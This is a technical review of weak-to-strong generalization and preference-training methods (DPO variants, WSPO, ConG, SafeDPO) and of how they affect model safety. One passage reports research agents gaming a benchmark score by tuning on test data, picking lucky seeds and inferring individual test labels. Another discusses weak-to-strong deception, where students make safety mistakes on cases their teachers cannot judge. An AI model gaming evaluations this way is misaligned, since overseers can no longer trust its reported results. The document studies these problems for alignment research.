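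The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family that differed in training compute by up to seven orders of magnitude. Students almost always outperformed their teachers, but how much varied by task. On 22 language classification tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of it with the smallest teachers, but could recover more than 40% when teacher and student were close in size. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people preferred, which was discouraging for preference training because reward models perform the same task.

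The students also learned some of their teachers' mistakes. On language tasks with a large gap between teacher and student, stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires correct labels. Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones.

Burns and colleagues warn that their setting may be too easy. Their strong models were trained on a great deal of human text, which included examples of human-level performance on these tasks, but no such examples would exist for superhuman abilities. A high PGR on a task also does not show how a student behaves where its teacher lacks knowledge.

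### The confidence loss

To reduce the copying of mistakes, Burns and colleagues added a term that trains the student towards its own predictions. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) writes the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\gamma)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x),y_{\text{weak}}\big)+\gamma\,\text{CE}\big(f(x),\hat f(x)\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. $f(x)$ is the student's predicted probability, $y_{\text{weak}}$ is the teacher's label, and $\hat f(x)$ is the student's prediction rounded to a definite answer. The weight $\gamma$ starts at zero and grows during training, so the student first learns the task from the teacher's labels and then learns more from its own predictions.

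Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so using this loss is equivalent to training on a weighted average of the teacher's and student's answers. The student can therefore keep its answer when the teacher is unsure, but not when the teacher confidently disagrees. Suppose the student leans towards "yes" and $\gamma=0.4$. If the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 30%, the target is $0.6\times0.3+0.4=0.58$, and the student keeps its answer. If the teacher gives "yes" only 5%, the target is 0.43, and training pushes the student towards "no".

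The confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest teacher trained the largest student. It helped less, or slightly hurt performance, when the models were close in size. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) found that the loss gave only a slight improvement on a harmlessness test with the much smaller GPT-2 models.

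The confidence loss favours what the student already predicts, which is the opposite of MACPO's aim. It also strengthens any wrong answer that the student predicts with high confidence.

### The best results of 2026

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working as research agents. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the task was to predict which of two chat responses is better. Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days and cost about $18,000.

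Several of the agents' methods select or weight the teacher's labels by how well they fit the student's internal representations. One, with a PGR of 0.93, looks without using labels for a direction in those representations that seems to separate right answers from wrong ones. It then gives more weight to examples where the teacher's label agrees with that direction. Another, with a PGR of 0.75, discards the half of the labels that least match how the student's representations group the examples. Like the confidence loss, these methods favour what the student already knows.

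When tested on new tasks, the best method in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second-best had 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse. According to Wen and colleagues, this method relied heavily on the predictions the student made before training, which were much weaker on code. Relying on the student therefore works only where the student is already fairly good.

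The score of 0.97 may be somewhat too high. The agents could submit predictions for scoring without limit, which let them tune their methods on the test data. Some picked lucky random seeds, and others worked out individual test labels from small changes in the score. Anthropic disqualified entries where it detected cheating. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, within the margin of error.

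A different approach discards labels that are probably wrong, whatever the student predicts. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, train a small network to judge from the teacher's internal activations whether its answer is correct. The network learns on a benchmark with known answers and then selects labels on other benchmarks of the same format. With OLMo2-1B as the teacher and OLMo2-13B as the student, average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests was:

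| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 43.1% |
| Student before training | 73.8% |
| Student trained on randomly chosen teacher labels | 74.7% |
| Student trained on the most trusted labels | 80.9% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 81.2% |

Uzunoğlu and colleagues report that the selected labels recover 95.9% of the possible gain, compared with 12.2% for the random ones. They measure this gain from the untrained student's score, whereas PGR is measured from the teacher's score. Even the untrained student would have a PGR of 81%, so PGR can be high when the student learned almost nothing from the weak labels.

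### Preference labels from a small model

All these results concern tasks with a small set of answers or a checkable solution. Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, tested whether weak labels are good enough to train a model that writes responses. Their teacher, OPT-125M, has only 125 million parameters. It learns from half of the HH-RLHF dataset with DPO, and its implicit reward then decides which response is better in each pair from the other half. The student first learns by SFT to reproduce the responses the teacher preferred, and then trains on the pairs with DPO. The baseline does the same with human labels on the same pairs. A separate reward model scored the trained students' responses:

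| Student | DPO on weak labels | DPO on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 4.84 | 4.63 |
| OPT-13B | 6.91 | 6.69 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.90 | 7.19 |
| Llama-2-7B | 8.52 | 8.20 |
| Gemma-7B | 7.49 | 7.28 |

GPT-4 judged the students trained on weak labels and on human labels about equal, so the safer conclusion is that the weak labels matched the human ones. The teacher's size hardly mattered. With OPT-1.3B as the student, labels from teachers of 125 million, 1.3 billion and 8 billion parameters led to scores of 4.84, 4.78 and 4.91. Labels from GPT-4, which was prompted but not trained on the dataset, led to a score of 4.52.

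These results seem to conflict with the PGR of about 10% that Burns and colleagues found for predicting preferences. One reason is that Burns and colleagues measured agreement with human labels, which are themselves unreliable. OPT-125M's labels matched the human labels on only 60.6% of pairs. Where they differed, the reward model's scores matched OPT-125M's label 44.3% of the time, and most of these pairs contained two responses of similar quality.

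Another reason is that much of the students' gain may not depend on the labels. Tao and Li trained OPT-1.3B only on pairs for which the teacher contradicted the human label, and its score still rose from about 2.2 to 4.0. In those pairs, the responses labelled as preferred averaged 5.2 and the rejected ones 5.5, so DPO pushed the student slightly in the wrong direction. But both kinds of response were far better than the untrained student's, so the SFT stage alone could have taught it a lot.

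In this method, the teacher chooses between two responses that people collected in advance, and its choice doesn't depend on how likely the student is to write either one.

### Weighting labels by the teacher's confidence

If a weak teacher is mostly wrong about close calls, training should rely less on them. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, multiply the loss for each pair by the teacher's confidence. Their teacher is a small reward model that gives each response a score $s$, and the weight is

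$$C=2\big(\sigma(s_w-s_l)-0.5\big)$$

where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. A lead of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.10, and a lead of 2 gives 0.76. With DPO, the method is called CW-DPO. Its loss is that of Diversified DPO with $C$ in place of the deviation $\delta_w$, so the weight has nothing to do with how unusual the preferred response is. CW-DPO therefore ignores familiarity too.

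Afzali and colleagues measured how often a reward model scored a trained student's response above that of its SFT version, so 50% means no improvement. The teachers had at most half a billion parameters and learned from 30% of the human labels. On HH-RLHF, averaged over four sizes of student in each model family, the results were:

| Labels for the student | OPT students | Qwen2.5 students |
|---|---|---|
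| Human, with DPO | 59.9% | 67.3% |
| Weak, with DPO, as in Tao and Li | 61.2% | 68.1% |
| Weak, with CW-DPO | 64.8% | 73.1% |

CW-DPO also did better on average than DPO trained on all of the human labels. Across four datasets, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 70.6% with CW-DPO and 65.1% with DPO, and OPT-1.3B averaged 68.8% with CW-DPO and 66.4% with DPO.

The weights explain only part of the lead over ordinary weak labels. Afzali and colleagues also trained their teacher differently, which raised its agreement with human labels from 54.9% to 64.8%. Comparing weight formulas comes closer to isolating the effect of the weights. When the researchers replaced their formula with $\sigma(s_w-s_l)$, which never falls below 0.5 and so treats pairs more evenly, the average for Qwen2.5-7B on three datasets dropped from 72.7% to 69.4%.

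The lead over human labels is less certain. The SFT versions learned from responses chosen using different labels, so the models appear to have been compared with different baselines. A model with a weaker baseline can score higher without writing better responses. Each figure also comes from a single run.

### Copying the change that alignment made

Instead of labelling pairs, a teacher can pass on how its own probabilities changed during preference training. Zhu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that a model's implicit reward is the logarithm of this change. Their method, WSPO, trains the strong model to change its probabilities in proportion:

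$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WSPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\left(\gamma\log\frac{\pi^s_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi^s_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi^w_{\text{aligned}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^w_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

The superscripts $s$ and $w$ mark the strong and weak models. If preference training doubled a response's probability under the weak model, the loss is zero when the response becomes $2^{1/\gamma}$ times as likely under the strong model. This factor is 2 for $\gamma=1$, 4 for $\gamma=0.5$ and about 1,000 for $\gamma=0.1$.

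WSPO does not need pairs, and it can learn from responses that people rejected, because the weak model's ratio indicates whether to raise or lower each response's probability. Unlike DPO, it sets a separate target for each response, so lowering the probabilities of good and bad responses together does not meet those targets. But if training made a good response less likely in the weak model, WSPO makes that response less likely in the strong model too.

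With Qwen2-1.5B as the teacher and Qwen2-7B as the student, Zhu and colleagues compared WSPO with DPO on the UltraFeedback dataset. Scores are win rates, corrected for length on AlpacaEval 2:

| Student | Test | Before | DPO | WSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B after the researchers' own SFT | AlpacaEval 2 | 11.5 | 14.1 | 26.8 |
| Qwen2-7B after the researchers' own SFT | Arena-Hard | 5.3 | 10.7 | 29.0 |
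| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 30.7 | 32.1 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Arena-Hard | 39.7 | 39.3 | 49.6 |

The teacher itself scored only 4.0 on Arena-Hard after DPO, and Zhu and colleagues do not explain why its small improvement became a large one in the student. They show that $\gamma$ is the ratio of the student's KL penalty to the teacher's, and they got better results with values below 1. At $\gamma=0.1$, the student trains as if its penalty were a tenth of the teacher's, so it can move much further from its starting point. This may partly explain the student's larger improvement.

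WSPO's ideal student multiplies its original probability of each response by a factor that depends only on the teacher, so WSPO does not reward responses for being unfamiliar to the student. Two responses with the same factor keep their original odds relative to each other, as two responses with equal rewards do under DPO.

### Responses chosen by contrast

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*, whose method is called ConG, uses the same change in the weak model to write better training responses. At each step, the weak model scores every candidate token by

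$$g=(1-\alpha)\log\frac{\pi^w_{\text{aligned}}}{\pi^w_{\text{ref}}}+\alpha\log\pi^w_{\text{aligned}}$$

and draws the next token with probability proportional to $e^g$. At $\alpha=1$, this is ordinary sampling from the aligned model. Lower values favour tokens that alignment made more likely.

Suppose a user says that their bread will not rise, and the weak model chooses the first word of its reply. Alignment lowered the probability of "Oh" from 40% to 30% and raised that of "Check" from 10% to 25%. Ordinary sampling would still pick "Oh" more often, but with $\alpha=0.3$, "Check" becomes about 2.2 times as likely as "Oh". A nonsense word that rose from 0.001% to 0.01% would have increased tenfold, a larger ratio than either of these, so the method first removes every token that is far less likely than the most likely one.

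Training then has two stages. The student first learns by SFT to reproduce these contrastive responses. It then trains with DPO to prefer them to its own responses. The table shows average scores over AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, with 3-billion-parameter teachers from the same model families:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 35.2 | 26.5 |
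| SFT with the confidence loss | 25.3 | 16.0 |
| WSPO | 25.6 | 18.1 |
| SFT on the aligned teacher's ordinary responses | 35.9 | 27.2 |
| DPO on weak labels, as in Tao and Li | 43.5 | 32.6 |
| ConG, first stage only | 48.0 | 36.7 |
| ConG, both stages | 52.7 | 41.6 |

The experiments compare ConG with ordinary DPO only when a model acts as its own teacher. With Qwen2.5-3B, ConG's length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2 was 35.9 and DPO's was 29.4. With Llama-3.2-3B, ConG scored 34.7 and DPO scored 31.4.

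WSPO made both students worse here, although it had gained about 10 points on Arena-Hard in Zhu and colleagues' own test. The two experiments used different models, and the settings may have suited one better than the other.

The teachers were also not very weak. After DPO, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 37.8 on these tests, more than the 7B student's 35.2 before training. About 70% of ConG's gain came from the first stage, in which the student imitates the contrastive responses. The student may therefore have improved mainly because those responses were better than its own.

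Of these later methods, ConG comes closest to rewarding unfamiliar responses, because its second stage trains the student to prefer another model's responses over its own. But the first stage has already made those responses familiar to the student. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* presents this familiarity as an advantage, since the two responses in a pair should then differ more in quality than in style.

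### The gap in quality as a rival explanation

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, the rival explanation for MACPO's gains, has more direct evidence from experiments with language models. In its main example, the student is Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that solves 76.0% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The teachers are Llama models with 3 billion and 1 billion parameters, which solve 75.7% and 44.4%:

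| Training | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None | 76.0% |
| SFT on the 3B model's responses | 70.3% |
| SFT on the 1B model's responses | 46.4% |
| DPO, preferring the 3B model's responses to the 1B model's | 81.5% |

Imitating either teacher made the student worse, but learning from the contrast between them made it better than both. Other models wrote both responses in each pair, so the student could not have learned which response was better from who wrote it.

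The recipe also worked beyond mathematics. Training the student to prefer responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model over those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one raised its average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data, which drew on much larger models and GPT-4o as a judge, raised it to 63.0.

A second experiment reversed the usual setup by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own, familiar responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. Its average score over eight benchmarks rose slightly, from 63.9 to 64.3. When it was trained to prefer the smaller model's responses instead, the average fell to 63.2. A student can therefore improve when every preferred response is its own, and in this experiment novelty did not make up for lower quality. Because the unfamiliar responses were also worse, the results don't establish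 that unfamiliarity itself is harmful.

The most extreme result comes from a test that defined quality as the number of bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 headings per response before training. Training it to imitate responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Pairs with equal numbers of headings had almost no effect. DPO can thus amplify the difference between two responses far beyond what either contains, which is useful if the difference is a real improvement but ruins the output if it is only a proxy for quality.

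To see how large the gap must be, the researchers built 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen2.5 models, and always marked the larger model's response as preferred. GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 to 5. The student's performance rose with the average gap between the two responses' scores up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The quality of the preferred response had a smaller effect. Preferred responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which was clearly weaker than the student, helped less than their gap predicted. Once the preferred responses were about as good as the student's own, further improvement added little.

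The gap in quality accounts for several of the earlier results. CW-DPO gives most weight to pairs that are easy for its teacher, and these tend to have the largest gaps. WSPO learns from the difference between a better and a worse version of one weak model. In Tao and Li's experiment, keeping only the pairs on which the teacher and people agreed widened the average gap from 1.23 to 2.27 reward points, but the student's score only changed from 4.84 to 4.78. This is consistent with a plateau, although having fewer pairs could also have limited the student's score.

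### Why a difference between weak teachers can help

The training gradient explains why the student in the earlier logistic-regression example moved along the difference between its two teachers. Each model is a vector $\theta$ that answers 1 to an input $x$ with probability $\sigma(\theta\cdot x)$. The correct answer is 1 whenever $\theta^*\cdot x\ge0$, and the inputs are random vectors equally likely to point in any direction, so a model's accuracy depends only on the angle between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$.

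The better teacher labels an input $y_c$ and the worse one labels it $y_r$. Training raises the log-probability of the first label and lowers that of the second. For any label $y$, the gradient of the log-probability is $(y-\sigma(\theta\cdot x))\,x$, so the difference between the two gradients is

$$\big(y_c-\sigma(\theta\cdot x)\big)x-\big(y_r-\sigma(\theta\cdot x)\big)x=(y_c-y_r)\,x$$

In this model, the student's own prediction cancels out of the update, so it makes no difference whether the student found the preferred answer likely or unlikely. Inputs on which the teachers agree contribute nothing, and averaged over the other inputs, the student moves in the direction $\theta_c-\theta_r$.

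Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles that the student and the two teachers make with $\theta^*$, and let all vectors have length 1. A small step improves the student if

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0\,e>0$$

where $e$ measures how much the difference between the teachers points in the same direction as the student's existing error. The first term is positive whenever the preferred teacher is the better one.

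For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, the first term is about 0.096. If the teachers' errors point in random directions in a space of 2,000 dimensions, the second term is typically about 0.013, so almost any such pair of teachers would help. The advantage shrinks as the student improves. At 95% accuracy, the first term is 0.007 and the second is typically 0.004.

The assumption about errors is the weakest part of the argument. Language models learn from similar text and often make the same mistakes, so $e$ could be much larger than it would be for random directions. The proof also omits the weight that DPO gives each pair, which depends on the student's probabilities.

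With real models too, a gap in quality between the preferred and rejected responses does not always improve the student. Two of the 21 Qwen2.5 datasets made the student worse. In both, the preferred responses came from the 72-billion-parameter model, while the rejected ones came from the 32-billion model in one dataset and the 14-billion model in the other. Although the preferred responses were excellent and came from a model other than the student, they became less likely during training, as did the rejected ones. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* suggests that this drop in likelihood does most harm when both responses are much better than the student's own, because training then suppresses good behaviour.

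## Safety when the preferred responses come from other models

Teaching a model to prefer excellent responses from a stronger model can work very badly in safety training. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used DPO to teach six models to refuse dangerous requests. Models that learned to prefer GPT-4o's responses to their own gave far more harmful answers than models that learned only from their own responses.

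### Seven sources of safety pairs

The six models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each first went through SFT on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples. Wang and colleagues then took 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, built preference pairs for them in seven ways, and trained each model on each set. In the table, "best" and "worst" are a reward model's choices, and the last column averages all six models:

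| Preferred response | Rejected response | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's | Model's own | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| A larger open model's | Model's own | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Dataset's preferred response | Model's own | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Best from the six models | Worst from the six models | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
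| Best from 11 models, including GPT-4o | Worst from the 11 models | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Dataset's preferred response | Dataset's rejected response | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Best of the model's own | Worst of the model's own | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.14 |

The figures are attack success rates on 100 requests from AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a success. The paper describes no attack beyond the plain requests, although it calls this a jailbreaking test. Training on the model's own responses gave the lowest rate for all six models, and an experiment with HH-RLHF prompts supported the same conclusion.

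General ability hardly depended on the source of the pairs. Wang and colleagues trained a separate set of models on UltraFeedback prompts and tested them on five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. For any one model, the average scores differed by at most 0.02 between recipes, though some individual scores differed more. Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored 0.50 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, when trained to prefer GPT-4o's responses, and 0.39 when trained on its own. On the knowledge test MMLU, it scored 0.37 with GPT-4o's responses and 0.43 with its own.

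Wang and colleagues did not report attack success before DPO, so the worst recipes may have made the models less safe or merely failed to make them safer. They also did not test whether the safest models refused harmless requests, although a model that refused everything would have had a perfect score.

### Learning a style instead of a rule

Wang and colleagues think the two responses in a pair are too easy to tell apart when they come from different sources. The training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps when GPT-4o wrote the preferred responses and the model being trained wrote the rejected ones, but it fell slowly when that model wrote both.

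The DPO gradient shows why a fast start could be a problem. Suppose both responses have 100 tokens, and training makes each token of GPT-4o's preferred response 28% more likely and each token of the model's own response 22% less likely. The two log-probabilities then change by about +25 and −25, which with $\beta=0.1$ gives an implicit reward margin of 5. The pair's weight in the gradient drops from 0.5 to 0.007. If a general shift towards GPT-4o's style alone produces this margin, learning almost stops before the model needs to distinguish dangerous requests from safe ones.

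The researchers trained a linear classifier to measure how easily preferred and rejected responses can be told apart. It separated GPT-4o's responses from the model's own almost perfectly, but its scores for the model's own best and worst responses overlapped. Across all models and recipes, attack success was lowest at moderate separability. Pairs that were very hard to separate also gave worse results, perhaps because the two responses barely differed in safety.

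The researchers then tried to find which feature of the responses revealed their source. They used pairs that compared the dataset's preferred responses with the model's own, and the attack success rate was 0.51 before any changes. Matching the average lengths of the two sides gave a rate of 0.49, removing stray formatting such as speaker labels and list symbols gave 0.60, and keeping only pairs that GPT-4 rated as equally relevant to the prompt gave 0.53. With 100 test requests, each rate has a standard error of about 0.05, so none of these changes clearly helped.

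When one model writes both responses, training can also teach it to rank the pairs correctly without changing what it writes. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes safety training for a small Brazilian-Portuguese model on pairs the model had generated itself. After DPO, the model ranked essentially all of the training pairs correctly, but its free responses did not change, even on the training prompts. The paper attributes this to the small dataset and the model's strong initial tendency to comply.

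### Rejected responses that nobody checked

Like SPIN, the three worst recipes also reject the model's own response every time, without checking that it is bad. All six models had already been through safety training, so some of those responses were probably refusals. If GPT-4o also refused, training on the pair taught the model to prefer GPT-4o's wording and lowered the probability of the model's own refusal. Likelihood displacement could make this worse, since the two refusals would probably be similar.

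The most informative comparison in the table is between the two recipes that use the dataset's preferred responses, which other models wrote. Both recipes also use the same prompts. Average attack success was 0.26 with the dataset's rejected responses and 0.57 with the model's own. Unfamiliar preferred responses therefore cannot explain the high rates by themselves. The cause must lie in the rejected responses, either because nobody checked them or because their style gave away their source.

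Results from the mixed pools favour the first explanation. In these pools, two responses could form a pair only if a reward model judged one better than the other, and most of the difference disappeared. Adding GPT-4o and four larger open models to the pool of six even lowered average attack success from 0.28 to 0.22. The larger pool still did worse than the model's own responses, but on four of the six models the gap was small enough to be due to chance. The gap was clearest for the two Llama models, where attack success was 0.25 with the larger pool and 0.10 with the model's own responses for one, and 0.30 and 0.16 for the other.

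Wang and colleagues also describe a version of the GPT-4o recipe in which a reward model decides which of the two sources gave the better response. This version would have tested the explanation directly, but their full table of safety results does not include it. They also controlled for length, format and relevance, but not for the safety of the rejected response.

Other studies show that unfamiliar preferred responses can make a model much safer if the labels are right. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, trained LLaMA-7B on general instructions and on PKU-SafeRLHF pairs of one safe and one unsafe response, both written by other models. On BeaverTails, a different set of harmful prompts, about 58% of answers were harmful after SFT, compared with about 40% after ORPO and about 12% after DPO. The DPO model refused about 2% or fewer of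 the harmless prompts.

*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) is a partial counterexample to *More is Less*. It uses pairs much like those in the worst recipes from *More is Less*, with the preferred response coming from a safer version of a model and the rejected one from the original. DPO on these pairs improved safety but made the text worse. Training the model to imitate the safer model's responses before DPO made its output both fluent and safe. However, this imitation also makes the preferred responses familiar, so the result doesn't show that unfamiliarity helped.

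Some independent evidence supports training a model on its own outputs. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that such training improved resistance to jailbreaks, most clearly to those that supply the first words of the model's reply. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a comparison of 32 models, warns that distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, may weaken safety. But finished models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence about who should write preference pairs.

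### When another measure reverses the ranking

Wang and colleagues also used an older measure, which counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no stock refusal phrases. On this measure, responses from the pool of 11 models led to lower attack success than the model's own responses for five of the six models, and tied for the sixth. The largest reversal was for Mistral-7B-v0.3, whose attack success was 0.12 with the pool and 0.68 with its own responses. When GPT-4o judged the answers, the figures were 0.05 with the pool and 0.03 with its own responses.

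GPT-4o's judgements are probably more reliable here, because a model can refuse without using a phrase on the list. In an extreme case, Mistral-7B-v0.1 trained on the dataset's own pairs had an attack success rate of 0.90 by keywords and 0.04 by GPT-4o's judgement. Average harmfulness scores were also better with the model's own responses than with the pool for all six models, although by less than 0.1 points for two.

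The keyword results show that models trained with different recipes learned to refuse in different ways. When Wang and colleagues asked for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities, the Llama-2-7B model trained on the pool apologised and said it lacked the skills, while the one trained on its own responses called the request inappropriate for the platform.

### Reconciling the results with MACPO

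Like the models in *More is Less*, MACPO's student learns to prefer other models' responses, but it received high reward scores for harmlessness. This does not necessarily contradict *More is Less*, because MACPO's rejected responses come from the student's negative copy, so training seldom suppresses a good refusal.

The two studies also measured different things. MACPO's harmlessness scores are average rewards on ordinary test prompts, while Wang and colleagues counted the most harmful answers to dangerous requests.

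An experiment could separate the effects of style and unchecked rejections by training copies of one model on the same prompts with different pairs:

| Preferred response | Rejected response | Prediction if style is the problem | Prediction if unchecked rejections are the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own, checked as safe | Model's own, checked as unsafe | Good | Good |
| Another model's, checked as safe | Model's own, checked as unsafe | Poor | Good |
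| Another model's, checked as safe | Negative copy's, checked as unsafe | Poor | Good |
| Another model's, rewritten in the model's style | Model's own, unchecked | Good | Poor |
| Another model's, checked as safe | Model's own, unchecked | Poor | Poor |

The reward gap between the two responses should be the same in all the checked sets, because its size can itself affect learning. The researchers would also need to test the model before DPO, include real jailbreaks and count refusals of harmless requests. If both problems matter, the second and fourth sets would give intermediate results.

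### Unfamiliar facts and false statements

A response can also be unfamiliar because it contains facts the model does not know. Training on such facts can make a model less accurate about what it already knew. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) describes SFT on a mixture of known and unknown facts. In the first one or two passes over the data, the model learned the question format and reached 93% accuracy on known facts held out from training. This accuracy then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the researchers left the unknown facts out, which is good evidence that those facts caused the decline.

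The distribution of new facts also matters. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) used artificial biographies with several types of knowledge. The model made more false statements when everything it learned about one type was new, and this had a larger effect than the share of new facts in the whole dataset. The errors also spread to other tasks. The study attributes them to the model paying less attention to the key names in a question and relying more on the surrounding words.

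Both results concern facts that are new to the model, so they don't imply that an unusual joke or a new way to phrase a refusal has the same effect. They are most relevant to methods that include SFT on other models' responses, such as MACPO. MACPO's perplexity filter may give some protection, because an answer that contains an unknown fact tends to have higher perplexity under the student model.

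The DPO results from *More is Less* are mildly reassuring. All six models scored higher on TruthfulQA after learning to prefer GPT-4o's responses than after learning from their own (0.52 versus 0.46 on average). But TruthfulQA covers popular misconceptions, and GPT-4o's answers may just have been more careful. The test doesn't measure whether the models lost factual knowledge they had before.

### Failures where the teacher lacks knowledge

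A weak teacher model cannot reliably correct a stronger student on matters the teacher does not understand. *Super(ficial)-Alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens on such matters when a second goal conflicts with safety. The student learned from the teacher's judgements which of two responses was more harmless. In some runs, it also trained on a competing goal, such as helpfulness.

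As expected, the competing goal caused some new mistakes about harmlessness. The researchers measured what share of these mistakes involved cases that the student understood and the teacher did not. They counted a model as understanding a case if, after training on correct labels, it gave the right answer with at least 75% confidence. When the models only had to judge responses, the share was around 20% or more, and it exceeded 50% in some runs with the weakest teacher. It grew as the gap in ability between the two models widened. Preference training produced the same pattern.

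Yang, Shen and colleagues call this weak-to-strong deception, but their experiments show where the mistakes occur, not why. The teacher's labels are least reliable on cases beyond its ability, so the student probably learns the safety goal less firmly there. A competing goal would then overturn those judgements first, even if the student could not detect the limits of its teacher's ability. A larger gap in ability also means more cases that only the student can handle, but the share of mistakes grew faster than the number of such cases, so this explains only part of the trend.

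Training only on correct labels that the teacher was confident about did not solve the problem. Having the weak model train an intermediate one, which then trained the strong one, helped somewhat. An average harmlessness score would not reveal such failures in a method like MACPO. Scoring the student separately on the topics where its teachers do worst would be more informative.

### SafeDPO, Balanced DPO and Suan

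Three recent methods change the DPO loss to make safety training more reliable. The experiments below apply them to PKU-SafeRLHF, where other models wrote both responses in each pair.

SafeDPO uses labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe. As Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, explain, it first corrects the pairs. If the preferred response is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, the two change places, and if both are unsafe, the method drops the pair. It then adds a margin $C$ to the DPO loss:

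$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SafeDPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(m-C\,(s_l-s_w)\big)\big],\qquad m=\beta\,(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)$$

Here $s$ is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, so the margin affects only pairs that contain one of each. With $C=5$, such a pair starts with a weight of 0.99 instead of 0.5, and still has a weight of 0.5 when the safe response leads by 5. SafeDPO therefore keeps training on pairs that would have little weight under DPO. Nguyen and colleagues show that the same margin follows from subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward of every unsafe response.

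Balanced DPO, from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, changes how strongly training pushes on each half of a pair. For each response, the researchers estimate $I$, the amount by which seeing the prompt reduces the model's average uncertainty about the next token. They interpret a high value as good comprehension and give the better-understood response less weight:

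$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\lambda_w\Delta_w-\lambda_l\Delta_l)\big)\big],\qquad \lambda_w=\frac{2I_l^{\alpha}}{I_w^{\alpha}+I_l^{\alpha}},\quad \lambda_l=2-\lambda_w$$

A further factor keeps the size of training steps close to DPO's. If $I$ is twice as high for the preferred response as for the rejected one and $\alpha=1.5$, their weights are 0.52 and 1.48, respectively. Zhao and colleagues found that $I$ tends to be higher for safe responses to dangerous prompts. In those cases, the method mostly lowers the probability of the unsafe response, which in theory increases the risk of likelihood displacement.

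They motivate the method with an experiment that resembles the one in *More is Less*. They split the training pairs into a half with small differences in $I$ and a half with large ones. The half with large differences gave larger leads in training but slightly worse safety. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the half with small differences did better by 1.3 and 4 percentage points on two tests. In both experiments, the pairs that were easier to fit were less useful.

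The next table gives the share of safe answers, averaged over two sets of harmful requests and two automated jailbreak attacks:

| Model | Before | DPO | SafeDPO | Balanced DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 79.6% | 83.8% | 81.5% | 88.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 57.8% | 71.6% | 69.6% | 79.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 66.8% | 76.8% | 74.3% | 80.5% |

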